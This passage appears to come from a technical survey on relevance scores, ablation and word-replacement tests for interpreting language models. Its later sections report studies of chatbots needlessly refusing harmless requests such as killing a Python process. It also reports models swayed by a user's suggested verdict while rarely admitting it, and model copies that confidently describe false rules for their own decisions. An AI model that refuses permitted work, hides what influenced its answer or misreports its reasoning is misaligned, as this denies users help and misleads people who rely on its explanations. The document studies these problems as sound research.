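| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder word as baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
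| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

LIME masks many random subsets of a text's words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. The figures are for its most thorough setting, which uses 3,000 masked versions of each text.

The second column is the most relevant to whether a large score shows influence. A single token almost always decided BERT's label, but gradient times input gave its top score to a different word in 41% to 71% of the texts. On the same model, the gradient norm identified the deciding token almost perfectly, although some researchers had dismissed this method because it has no sign. On the LSTM with two planted tokens, gradient times input did better than the gradient norm, which found only about half of the planted tokens.

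Small choices mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of a token's gradient, instead of taking the gradient's length, lowers the result for BERT from at least 0.87 to at most 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel. Bastings and colleagues also show a film-review sentence in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient times input and LIME, and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected the model of favouring certain names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

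Planted words make an easy test because they decide the output on their own and never occur with the wrong label. A method that fails to find them deserves little trust on other words, at least for the same kind of model. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because ordinary words share their influence with others. Even when no single word decides the output, some word still gets the highest score, and a test in which every text has a decisive word can't show how often that happens.

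The test is easy to repeat on other models. For the Moral Machine model, Goel and colleagues could add an invented character type to a fifth of the dilemmas, make it determine the answer in those dilemmas, retrain the model, and check whether the invented type gets the highest score. This would take little computing and would show whether gradient-weighted attention finds a decisive token in this architecture.

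### A password hidden in an essay

Current language models read much longer texts than BERT did, and most of a long prompt may be irrelevant to a given answer. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested where relevance scores fall in such prompts. Each prompt begins with general instructions, followed by a long text on an unrelated subject, such as taking earplugs to an island off the coast of Maine. The text contains the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", and the prompt ends by asking for the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, the researchers computed scores for the word "Yin" in the answer and added up the share that fell on the instructions, the password sentence and the question.

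Most of the experiments used LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model that accepts about 4,000 tokens. In the shortest prompts, more than half of the total score fell on the irrelevant text. (The paper gives the shortest length as 100 tokens in one place and 500 in another.) At 1,000 tokens, the irrelevant share for six existing methods was between 79% and 89%. The results for 10,000 tokens come from two other models, Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the share was over 94% for every existing method.

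These totals sound devastating, but even equal scores for all tokens would move the total towards the irrelevant text as it grows. Dividing each method's share by the share under equal scores gives a fairer picture. These are the figures for Mistral-7B:

| Method | Share on relevant parts, 1,000 tokens | Multiple of an equal share | Share on relevant parts, 10,000 tokens | Multiple of an equal share |
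|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.2% | 1.0 | 0.7% | 1.0 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.4 | 1.2% | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 13.6% | 1.9 | 1.8% | 2.5 |
| Shapley values by sampling (TokenSHAP) | 15.5% | 2.2 | 3.7% | 5.2 |
| Learned weighting of attention heads (AT2) | 20.4% | 2.8 | 5.6% | 7.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues' own method (ABO) | 45.3% | 6.3 | 15.4% | 21.4 |

By this measure, the methods in the table distinguish relevant from irrelevant tokens better in the longer prompt. The total is poor because thousands of irrelevant tokens each have a small score, and unsigned scores like the gradient norm never cancel. The results are worse on LLaMA-2-7B, where gradient times input falls below an equal share at 4,000 tokens.

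The experiment is strong evidence against adding up scores over passages, for example to claim that a model relied mostly on one part of a document. It is less informative about the single highest-scoring word, because Zhang and colleagues report totals rather than how often "Yin" had the highest score. The scores were still useful for ranking tokens. In another test, Zhang and colleagues asked questions about long documents after deleting the 95% of tokens with the lowest scores. A Qwen model still answered 36% of the questions correctly when AT2's scores were used, compared with none when all tokens had equal scores.

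Zhang and colleagues call the essay irrelevant by construction, but they report no run in which they removed it and measured the probability of "Yin". Although the essay contains nothing about the password, it could still shift that probability a little through its length or style, or by moving the password to a different position. They found that when a prompt contains three conflicting passwords, the model tends to choose the first, so position affects its answer. Some of the essay's score may therefore reflect small real effects. It is hard to believe that these make up nine tenths of the influence on a password that appears only once, but a comparison without the essay would have settled the question.

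### First tokens, punctuation and headings

In the example that Zhang and colleagues display, the misplaced scores gathered on punctuation and on common words such as "the" and "of". This happens partly because an attention head's weights must add up to 1 at every position, even where no word is relevant to the head's function. A head that connects pronouns with names, for example, has nothing to connect at most positions. Models learn to put the surplus weight on a token that contributes little, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink by this mismatch between high attention and low information. It reports that in LLaMA and similar models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

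The first token is a convenient sink because language models process text in one direction. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself, so its content does not depend on the rest of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) adds a reason why a sink is useful. Each layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the positions could become too similar to be useful. Attention to the sink slows this blending.

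Large attention weights lead to large relevance scores. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies the gradients by these weights. The weights also affect the gradients themselves, because a small change in what a token contributes reaches every position that attends to it. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) measured gradients inside several models during a training step and found that they were consistently most concentrated at the first token. These were gradients of the training error rather than of a single answer, but attention weights can affect the gradients of any output in the same way.

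The first token can influence the model's output. Many models begin every text with a special marker, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that removing it from a model trained with it greatly reduces performance. A large score on the marker may therefore correctly predict that deleting it would matter. But the marker has this influence because it comes first. In models trained without a fixed marker, the sink forms at whatever token is first. If a prompt for such a model starts with "Criminal: 3", part of the score for "Criminal" may come from its position, and "Man" would have received that part in the same place.

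Specialists still disagree about how much sinks contribute. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off individual attention heads in three models and found that, in deeper layers, heads that attend mostly to the first token matter less for answering exam questions. But *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis according to which the sink holds global information that shapes the output. In a model that reads in only one direction, a fixed first token has the same internal state in every prompt, so information held there could not be about the particular text, though it could affect how the model processes any text.

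Other tokens can also absorb surplus attention. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) examined a translation model in which attention collects on language tags and punctuation, wherever they appear. Frequent punctuation marks attract more attention than rare ones. The Moral Machine model's input has no punctuation, but each dilemma contains dozens of tokens for absent characters. Some of these may absorb surplus attention, which could also explain the score of 0.03 for the missing doctors.

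Headings are harder to interpret because they look like concepts. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a new relevance score and applies it to prompts with headings such as "Sentence" and "Question", which both score highly. The paper's interpretation is that the models take the prompt's layout into account, which is plausible because a heading indicates what kind of text follows. The heading "Evaluation" could score highly too, and a reader might take that as a sign that the model was thinking about being evaluated. The scores also depend on how the software splits words into tokens. "Passage", which every model in the comparison splits in two, scores lower than "Question", which stays whole.

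Some researchers leave the first token out of their results. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced what activates individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found that in later layers, most of the attribution goes to the marker at the beginning of the text. They suspect an attention sink and leave the marker out of all their experiments. This makes sense for describing what each neuron responds to, because a marker present in every text cannot distinguish one neuron's role from another's. But the omitted share matters for claims about a word's influence. If the marker has 60% of the total and "Criminal" has 10%, leaving out the marker and rescaling the rest raises "Criminal" to 25%. Researchers who leave out a token should report its share of the total.

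### Scores on positions inside a model

The scores discussed so far are for words in the input. Many studies instead score positions inside the network, for instance by changing the model's internal state at each token and measuring the effect. They usually print the result over the word at that position. This is misleading if the internal state represents much more than that word, as it often does after a few layers.

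Arora and colleagues measured how quickly neurons come to depend on distant tokens as layers get deeper. They chose 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, found the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, and traced the activation back to the input tokens. The nearest eight tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. In later layers, more and more of the activation came from further back. A neuron that is active at the word "Criminal" may therefore be responding to something several sentences earlier.

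In *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), Sun, Kong and colleagues traced one such transfer. They gave models four-option factual questions, preceded by a passage arguing for a wrong option, and studied the cases where the passage changed the answer. In Llama 3, the answer depends largely on a single attention head in layer 17, which copies whichever option it attends to. Its attention depends on a quantity that the model stores at each option's tokens, including the line break at the end. Heads in earlier layers set this quantity, attending mainly to the persuasive keywords in the passage and the punctuation next to them.

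To test this chain, Sun and colleagues replaced the keywords with anonymous substitutes and copied in the output of eight of the earlier heads from a run with the original keywords. The probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 60 percentage points, which is 72% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Information from a keyword such as "Nigeria" had reached the answer options even though the text no longer contained the keyword.

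Sun and colleagues did not compute relevance scores, but their result suggests that scoring the internal states just before layer 17 would probably give the line break after the favoured option a high score. "Nigeria" might get a low one because its information had already moved elsewhere. The high-scoring indents in the study by Im and colleagues may be a similar case. Tracing the score back to the input avoids this mislabelling, provided the method follows the information through every layer. Even then, the line break might keep a real share of the score. It has no meaning that could favour one answer over another, but deleting it could change the answer because the model stores information about the option there.

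## Removing the word: what ablation shows and where it misleads

A large relevance score for "Criminal" implies a prediction: without the word, the output would have been different. Ablation checks this by taking the word away. The analyst runs the model on the full text x, removes word i, runs the model again and subtracts:

effect of word i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Ablation requires no attribution method, and its result is observed model behavior. But the meaning of that result depends on how the analyst removed the word and what else the text contains.

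### Running the test

An analyst can remove a word by deleting it, replacing it with a placeholder token, setting its vector to zero, or stopping other tokens from attending to it. Replacing it with another real word is a different test, because the new word has its own meaning.

Removing almost any word changes the output a little, so the effect of removing one word needs to be compared with the effect of removing others. The simplest comparison is with random words from the same text. Words matched for position and frequency are better, because models process first tokens and common punctuation differently from other tokens, whatever the text is about. If removing "Criminal" lowers the target by 0.20 and removing comparable words lowers it by 0.15 on average, only 0.05 of the effect is specific to "Criminal".

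The measured effect of removing a word also depends on the target. If the target is a probability close to 1, a large change in the logit can look small. Suppose a word contributes 3 to a logit of 6. Removing the word halves the logit, but the probability only falls from 0.998 to 0.953.

Many published tests remove several words at once, because they are meant to grade a whole ranking. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use the two standard measures:

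comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top words alone)

f is the probability the model assigns to the answer it gave for the full text. Say a model gives a 95% probability that a 20-word review is negative. That probability is 40% without the top two words and 90% with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 (0.95 − 0.40), and sufficiency is 0.05 (0.95 − 0.90). The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low value means that the words suffice. Hase and colleagues average each measure over the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. For a 20-word review, only the 5% setting isolates the top word, so a good average is weak evidence about that word alone.

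In the Moral Machine dilemma, removing the word takes away a person along with the category, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the category. In the hand-worked model, the effect of "Criminal" measured by removal is +0.2, the same as its score under the zero baseline, which makes the label appear to have helped.

### Two words that do the same job

Suppose a prompt describes somebody as "a convicted criminal", and a model outputs 1 if it treats the person as an offender and 0 if it does not. It could use the two words in at least three ways:

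| | Each word adds ½ | Either word is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one word | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing one word | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single effects | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each word | ½ | ½ | ½ |

If either of two words is enough to produce the effect, removing one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though the model uses both. If the model needs both words, removing either one removes the whole effect, and the two measured effects add up to twice the total. The effects of removing single words therefore can't be added up as shares of the total effect.

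With two words, the Shapley value of a word is the average of the effect of removing it from the full text and the effect of adding it to a text with neither word. This average is (0 + 1)/2 if either word is enough and (1 + 0)/2 if the model needs both. Shapley values therefore give redundant words credit, but they are the same in all three columns, so they cannot show how the words' effects combine. Measuring the two effects separately does distinguish the three cases.

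Ordinary language is redundant. A prompt that calls somebody a criminal often also mentions a conviction or a prison, so if removing "criminal" has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model ignores it. The natural next test is to remove all the words about crime together. Removing pairs is not always enough, because if three words are redundant, the one left in preserves the output.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete account would need a run for every combination of parts, or 2ⁿ runs for n parts. For a 20-word sentence, that is about a million runs. Their method scores components inside a model, such as attention heads, rather than words. At each training step, it picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components alone, and replaces the activity of the others with their activity on a different prompt. It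 then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps more of its original behaviour. The scores therefore depend on how components perform in groups.

In one experiment, GPT-2, an early language model, had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. When the researchers replaced the activity of one attention head at a time, one head ranked among the lowest, but their group-based method gave it a high score. The paper does not explain the difference. Other heads may be able to do the same job, so that this head matters only when they are replaced too. That would match the column of the table in which either word is enough.

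### A text with a hole in it

The main objection to ablation is that it produces inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. Deleting the last word of "The passenger is a criminal" leaves "The passenger is a", and the model may react to the broken sentence rather than to the missing information.

According to Hase and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues observed in 2019 that when a model does worse on inputs with features removed, it is hard to tell whether the lost information or the strangeness of the input is responsible. Their remedy was to remove the features from the training data too, train a new model on that data so that the gaps are no longer unusual, and measure how much worse it does. But this method evaluates large sets of explanations together instead of one decision, and it describes the new model rather than the original. It also doesn't solve redundancy, because a model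 trained without "criminal" can learn to rely on "convicted", and its accuracy may hold up even if the original model relied on "criminal".

Hase and colleagues think the objection needs a different basis. They argue that, for a particular trained model, there is no doubt that changing the words caused the output to change. The problem is that the model's response to an input unlike any in its training depends heavily on things nobody meant to measure, such as its random starting weights, while people expect the result to reflect what the model learned about the words as evidence.

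Their example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. If the analyst removes a word by replacing it with a placeholder, the input is always that placeholder alone, which never occurred in training. Suppose the model rates the placeholder 50% likely to be negative and "terrible" 95%. The effect of "terrible" is then 0.45. Another model, trained on the same data from a different random start, might also rate "terrible" 95% but rate the placeholder 90%. The effect would then be only 0.05, even though both models have learned the same thing about "terrible".

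There is good reason to try more than one way of removing a word, because the method can change how much accuracy the model loses. Hase and colleagues compared five methods, using ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa (a similar model) on two classification tasks. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and took the loss of accuracy as a sign of how strange the remaining input was to the model. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with placeholders or blocked attention to them. For BERT on sentences from film reviews, setting the words' numbers to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than placeholders did. For RoBERTa on the same sentences, deleting words lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

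The fifth way averages the model's predictions over plausible words for each gap. It was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best way, which is surprising because it produces the most natural texts. The new words may have supplied evidence of their own. If so, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange the texts are.

Hase and colleagues' own remedy is to train models on texts with gaps as well. They added a copy of every training text with at least half of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with gaps. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

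Training with gaps also changed the ablation results. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the researchers tried random sets of words and kept the one whose removal hurt most. Its comprehensiveness was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained with gaps. Much of the effect in the ordinary models may therefore have come from the unfamiliar input, although the two kinds of model might also use the words differently.

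This remedy helps only people who train the model themselves. For a language model that is already trained, a simpler option is to remove a whole sentence, so that the remaining text is still something a person could have written.

### How the removal method changes the ranking of attribution methods

Zhao and Shan (2024) responded to the objection with a "soft" test, which has become a common way of grading relevance scores. It removes words at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores, by setting the numbers that represent them to zero. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in the text nine times out of ten in the sufficiency version and one time out of ten in the comprehensiveness version. The test then measures how much the model's next-word predictions change, relative to how much they change when every word is set to zero.

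Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favours methods with large scores. If all the scores are high, most of the text stays in place and the predictions move less, even if the scores are in the wrong order. These are some of their sufficiency results for film reviews and a Llama model, where higher is better:

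| Source of the scores | Average number of words kept | Sufficiency result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chan's own method (Grad-ELLM) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention weights in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |

Random scores beat all six established methods in this comparison. Huang and Chan's correction raises all scores for a text to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.3 lowers their average from 0.6 to 0.45 and preserves their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

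After the correction, random scores had the lowest average on sufficiency for both models in the study, Llama and Mistral. On comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight other methods on one model and two on the other.

The methods generally beat random scores only when the target share was above one half. Huang and Chan leave open whether the models need more context to do the task or the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the test offers little support for explaining a decision by one or two top words. The test still sets words to zero, which was among the more disruptive options in Hase and colleagues' comparison.

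The removal method also affects how scores for components inside a model are graded. In most of their experiments, Arora and colleagues replaced a component's activity with its activity on a contrasting prompt. One of their measures, compactness, is high if a few top-ranked components are enough for the model to keep preferring the original answer. For individual neurons, Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients, had higher compactness than AttnLRP on all eight tasks.

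When the researchers set components to zero instead, gradient methods that had been strong did much worse, and AttnLRP performed much better than Expected Gradients. Replacement preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the form of the question, and removes only what distinguishes them, whereas zeroing removes both. A paper that calls one attribution method more faithful than another should therefore name the kind of removal it used.

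### A suggestion that the models rarely mention

The study by Im and colleagues compares two complete prompts, so neither has a gap where a word was removed. It uses Scruples, a collection of real-life anecdotes with an online community's judgements about who was in the wrong. A model reads an anecdote and answers whether its author was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user adds, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

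That sentence lowered agreement with the community's judgement from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma, and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. Yet a keyword search of 500 responses per model, followed by a manual check, found only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that acknowledged the suggestion. The search may have missed some, but the models' written reasoning was a poor guide to the suggestion's influence.

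To trace the suggestion's influence through the model, the researchers ran a finished response through it twice, once after each prompt. Because the response is fixed, any difference in the model's next-word predictions comes from the suggestion. They trained the editing module described earlier, which works near the middle layer, to make the predictions after one prompt resemble those after the other. For DeepSeek, it closed 47.8% of the gap between the two sets of predictions.

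The next step was to find out which of the module's edits mattered. Im and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to score each edit, with no edits at all as the baseline. For each response, they took the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, cancelled them one at a time, and measured how much worse the match became. They then computed the rank correlation between the ten scores and the ten effects. The table gives the median over responses, along with two comparisons:

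| What they correlated with the effect of cancelling an edit | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients score | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Score from RelP, a relative of LRP | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The comparison with size matters because a large edit tends to have a large effect wherever it is, and its size can be measured without an attribution method. The Integrated Gradients scores were more informative than size, clearly for Gemma and by a smaller margin for DeepSeek.

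The way the ten edits were chosen probably inflates the correlations. Half of them had the largest scores in the response, so a method that can only separate a few important edits from the rest would still do fairly well. When the researchers cancelled every edit in ten example responses, the correlation was lower. They suspect that most edits have small scores and small effects, where noise dominates. The scores were therefore better at picking out a few strong candidates than at ranking the rest.

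Many of the largest scores were on line breaks and the question itself, as well as the indents mentioned earlier. In one anecdote, the writer had complained about a flight delay in front of the flight attendants. An edit at a single indent, which imitated the absence of the suggestion, made Gemma more likely to write about the attendants' poor "behavior" instead of their "service".

These results all come from edits made by the researchers' own module, and the unmodified model might use other routes. Im and colleagues therefore treated the high scores as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model with activation patching, which copies internal states from a run with one prompt into a run with the other. They patched the question and the meaningless tokens, and measured how much this closed the gap between the two sets of predictions.

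Patching both groups closed 16.2% of the gap in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Across the tests, this kind of patching closed about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the gap as patching the same number of random tokens. As hypothesized, these positions carry part of the suggestion's influence. Im and colleagues call that part substantial, but more than 80% of the gap remained in both models. Some of the remaining influence may travel through other positions or reach the response in other layers.

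### Scores as hypotheses

Im and colleagues use relevance scores to pick candidates, then test them with interventions. This makes sense when there are many candidates, because scoring every token of a 2,000-token response takes 16 steps with their settings, while cancelling the edits one by one takes 2,000 runs. The scores don't always have to be right, as long as the analyst tests the candidates before claiming anything about them.

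The search experiments by Hase and colleagues give some idea of how useful relevance scores are for choosing which words to test. They allowed each method about 1,000 passes through a model to find the best set of words in a text, judged by sufficiency or comprehensiveness. One method tried random sets. Another spent a quarter of its passes computing LIME scores and the rest testing the sets those scores favoured. Across five datasets, two kinds of model and both measures, the search with LIME scores beat the random search in 11 of 20 comparisons, often by very little. Choosing sets at random therefore worked about as well, at least on short texts.

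A local search, which starts from random sets and keeps any small change that improves the result, did better than both. All these searches were scored on the measure they optimised, so the comparison is of their efficiency and does not show that the winning sets are good explanations.

More basically, relevance scores may add little to looking at examples. They describe what mattered in inputs the analyst already has. An analyst who runs the model on a range of inputs and notes which features go with which outputs may learn the same thing without the scores. Scores for familiar inputs are also a poor guide to what the model would do with very different ones.

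Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether such tools help. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. Each input had ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and each rule depended on one to four of them. Another language model saw ten inputs and the decisions made on them, inferred a rule, and used it to predict the decisions on 90 more. In some runs it also received relevance scores for the fields in the ten examples.

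The usefulness of the scores depended on whether the model under study could accurately describe its own rule. Some copies had learned to state their true rule, and asking them for their reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool. Others gave no explanation, or confidently described a false rule that used entirely different fields. For those copies, gradient-based scores raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points compared with using the ten examples alone. Three other kinds of tool that read a model's internal states gave no reliable benefit.

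So relevance scores can add only a little to a small set of examples, even when the rule is simple and the fields have names. The most useful scores in this experiment came from RelP, which did so badly on Im and colleagues' edits.

Zhong and colleagues chose the ten examples at random. An analyst who could choose them might start with one input and change one field at a time to test each field's influence directly. That could make up for some of the missing scores, though it would still miss redundant fields.

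## Replacing the word: synonyms, opposites and inert words

Replacing "Criminal" with "Man" in a Moral Machine dilemma keeps the person, leaves no gap in the input, and changes only what kind of person is in danger. The measured effect then depends on two words, the original a and the replacement b:

effect of a rather than b = f(x with a) − f(x with b)

In the hand-worked model, replacing "Man" with "Criminal" changes the output by −0.8, but replacing "Burglar" with "Criminal" would change nothing if the model gave both words the same weight. An analyst who claims that a word mattered should therefore say which word it is being compared with.

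If no single alternative stands out, the analyst can average over many. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) hides the word, uses BERT to estimate how likely each candidate b is in the gap, and weights the outputs accordingly:

average output = Σ p(b given the other words) × f(x with b)

Suppose a model refuses the question "How do I kill a Python process?" with probability 0.30, although "kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a running program. With "stop" the probability is 0.05, and with "terminate" it is 0.25. If the words are weighted by their likelihood of filling the gap, 0.6 for "kill", 0.3 for "stop" and 0.1 for "terminate", the average refusal probability is 0.22, only 0.08 below the original. This average doesn't show that "stop" lowers refusal by 25 percentage points and "terminate" by only 5. The difference is also small because the original word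 is one of the candidates, so a word that is easy to guess gets a low score even when replacing it has a large effect.

Replacing words also keeps the text natural. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite the words that an attribution method highlights, and compares this with inserting placeholders, deleting the words and blocking attention to them. The rewritten texts consistently resembled the models' usual inputs. Rankings of attribution methods were consistent under rewriting but differed significantly under the other edits. However, the new word brings its own meaning.

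### Five edits

Suppose a model judges who is at fault in the report "The driver was drunk and hit a parked car", and "drunk" has a large relevance score. Five edits test different explanations for the score.

| Edit | Example | If the verdict changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "intoxicated" for "drunk" | The model responds to the particular word, or to a difference in tone | The shared meaning may matter, or the word has no influence |
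| Opposite | "sober" for "drunk" | The word has influence | The word has no influence here, or other words carry the same information |
| Word of the same class | "drugged" for "drunk" | The response is specific to alcohol or to the word | The response may cover the whole class |
| Inert word elsewhere | "van" for "car" | Editing alone disturbs the model | The other changes are not just a result of editing |
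| Same word, harmless sense | "drunk with happiness" | The model takes the neighbouring words into account | The word outweighs its context |

The edits are most informative together. If replacing "drunk" with either "intoxicated" or "sober" leaves the verdict unchanged, "drunk" probably has no influence of its own, perhaps because the model blames anyone who hits a parked car. If only "sober" changes the verdict, the model responds to something that "drunk" and "intoxicated" have in common. Even if "drugged" gets the same verdict as "drunk", the model may not be using a general concept of being unfit to drive, since it could have learned a separate penalty for each word.

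Synonyms are never exact. "Intoxicated" is rarer and more formal than "drunk", and the tokenizer may split it into more tokens, so a changed result with one synonym is weak evidence that the model ignores meaning. It helps to try several. Replacing a word with its opposite changes the correct answer, so a competent model should react, but so would a model that had only learned one response per word. Replacing labels with arbitrary symbols is a way to check for this.

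### Harmless requests that models refuse

Chatbots learn to refuse dangerous requests, and some also refuse harmless ones that sound similar. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 questions that use alarming words in a harmless sense or setting, such as where to buy a can of coke. They tested several models, including Llama 2 with and without its original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message.

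With the system prompt, Llama 2 refused 38% of the questions outright and another 21.6% in part. Without it, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. The questions were the same in both runs, so their wording alone can't explain how often the model refused.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words or phrases. This explanation fits some answers well. When asked about ways of killing time at an airport, Llama 2 first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. The explanation fits less well where the model refused 24 of 25 questions set in harmless contexts such as sport and video games, because it had usually recognised the context. For example, its reply to a question about the game Call of Duty ruled out advice on killing "whether in a video game or in real life".

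Newer models refuse fewer such questions. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Over-Refusal* that DeepSeek-R1 at least partly refused 3.9% of 340 harmless prompts, and Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%. None of the four models they tested refused any of 25 questions asking for definitions or basic facts about dangerous things, so an alarming word is not always enough to cause a refusal.

Yuan and colleagues also marked the words in each prompt that they expected to trigger refusals, and measured how well attribution methods picked out these words in Llama 3.1 8B. Shapley values reached an accuracy of 0.82, Integrated Gradients 0.76, and masking one word at a time 0.71. These figures measure agreement with human expectations. Masking is the most direct test of a single word's influence, but its results agreed least with those expectations. Either some of the expected words had little effect,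 or masking missed some words because others in the prompt could have the same effect.

### "Dangerous" and "explode"

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, used relevance scores to explain why models refuse. They built a program that repeatedly rewrites a request and keeps versions that are harmless but likely to be refused. The program produced 582 test prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B refused about 65% of them. They computed gradient norms for the words in some of the prompts and found high values on words such as "dangerous" and "explode". They concluded that needless refusals stem from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on superficial cues "rather than understanding the full instruction".

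Their main evidence is a table of three refused prompts, each with a rewritten version that the model answered:

| Refused | Answered | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour | "bold", "burst" | Two words change at once |
| How to "overpower" someone with spiciness in a dish | "impress" | The request changes |
| How to "bomb" the test at school | "fail" | The original is ambiguous |

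These pairs are replacement tests. They are better evidence than the gradient norms beside them because they show what the model did when the words changed. But there are only three pairs, and the researchers wrote the alternatives by hand.

The cake pair can't show whether "dangerous", "explode" or the combination caused the refusal. Separating these would take two more prompts, one with "bold" and "explode" and one with "dangerous" and "burst". In the second pair, overpowering and impressing a guest are different aims. Of the replacements, "fail" comes closest to a synonym, but "bomb", "test" and "school" in one sentence also allow a violent reading. A model that used the whole sentence might therefore treat it as more dangerous than a model that reacted to "bomb" alone.

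Wu and colleagues report one verdict per prompt, although the setting they used for this part of the study makes the model's answers vary from run to run. If a model refused each version of a prompt half the time, a quarter of all pairs would still show a refusal followed by an answer by chance. Their system prompt also told the model to open with a fixed refusal sentence if a request was unsafe. They chose it to get more refusals and clearer signals, but Llama 2's results on XSTest show how much such a prompt can affect refusals.

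Each relevance score is the absolute value of a gradient, so a word that made refusal less likely could score as high as one that made it more likely. After the replacement, the highest scores moved to words like "recipe" and "cake", which Wu and colleagues interpret as a shift of attention to harmless content. But some word always scores highest, and it could no longer be "dangerous" or "explode". Wu and colleagues also didn't try replacing an inert word, for example "party" with "gathering", so we don't know how often the verdict would have changed after any edit at all.

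Wu and colleagues support their conclusion with word clouds of the three highest-scoring tokens in each prompt, where "Manipulate", "Exploit" and "Fraud" stand out. But their program itself puts such words in the prompts, because several of its rewriting instructions call for adding violent, prejudiced or otherwise sensitive words. It then selects prompts for the refusals they cause. A word cloud shows how often a word is among the top three, which depends on how common the word is in the prompts. The share of a word's occurrences that reach the top three would be more informative.

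Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, have a similar problem with a much larger collection of 450,000 prompts for 25 models. They computed Integrated Gradients on a small classifier trained to imitate each model's refusals, so the scores describe the classifier, not the model. They also divided each score by the word's frequency in English. A word that scores 0.02 and occurs once per million words therefore gets an adjusted score ten times that of a word that scores 0.2 and occurs a hundred times per million. This may help explain why the fragment "ians" is among the top triggers for several models. They did not test the triggers by replacing them.

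### One replacement in a harmless request

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who hid passwords in long essays, supply the missing control in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They took harmless prompts that models refuse, replaced one word with a synonym without harmful associations, and sampled ten answers to each version. All eight models, from four families, received the same rewritten texts. The synonyms lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points, and every confidence interval included zero.

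The inert edits also control for regression to the mean. A model refuses some prompts only by chance, so prompts chosen because the model refused them may be refused less often on a second try, even without an edit. In that case refusals would also have fallen after the inert edits, but they hardly fell.

The two ends of the range differ in reliability. The 28 points come from 476 prompts for Qwen3.5-4B, the model the researchers had used to develop their procedure. The 3 points come from Llama-3.2-3B, which refused so few of these requests that the researchers could test only 33 prompts.

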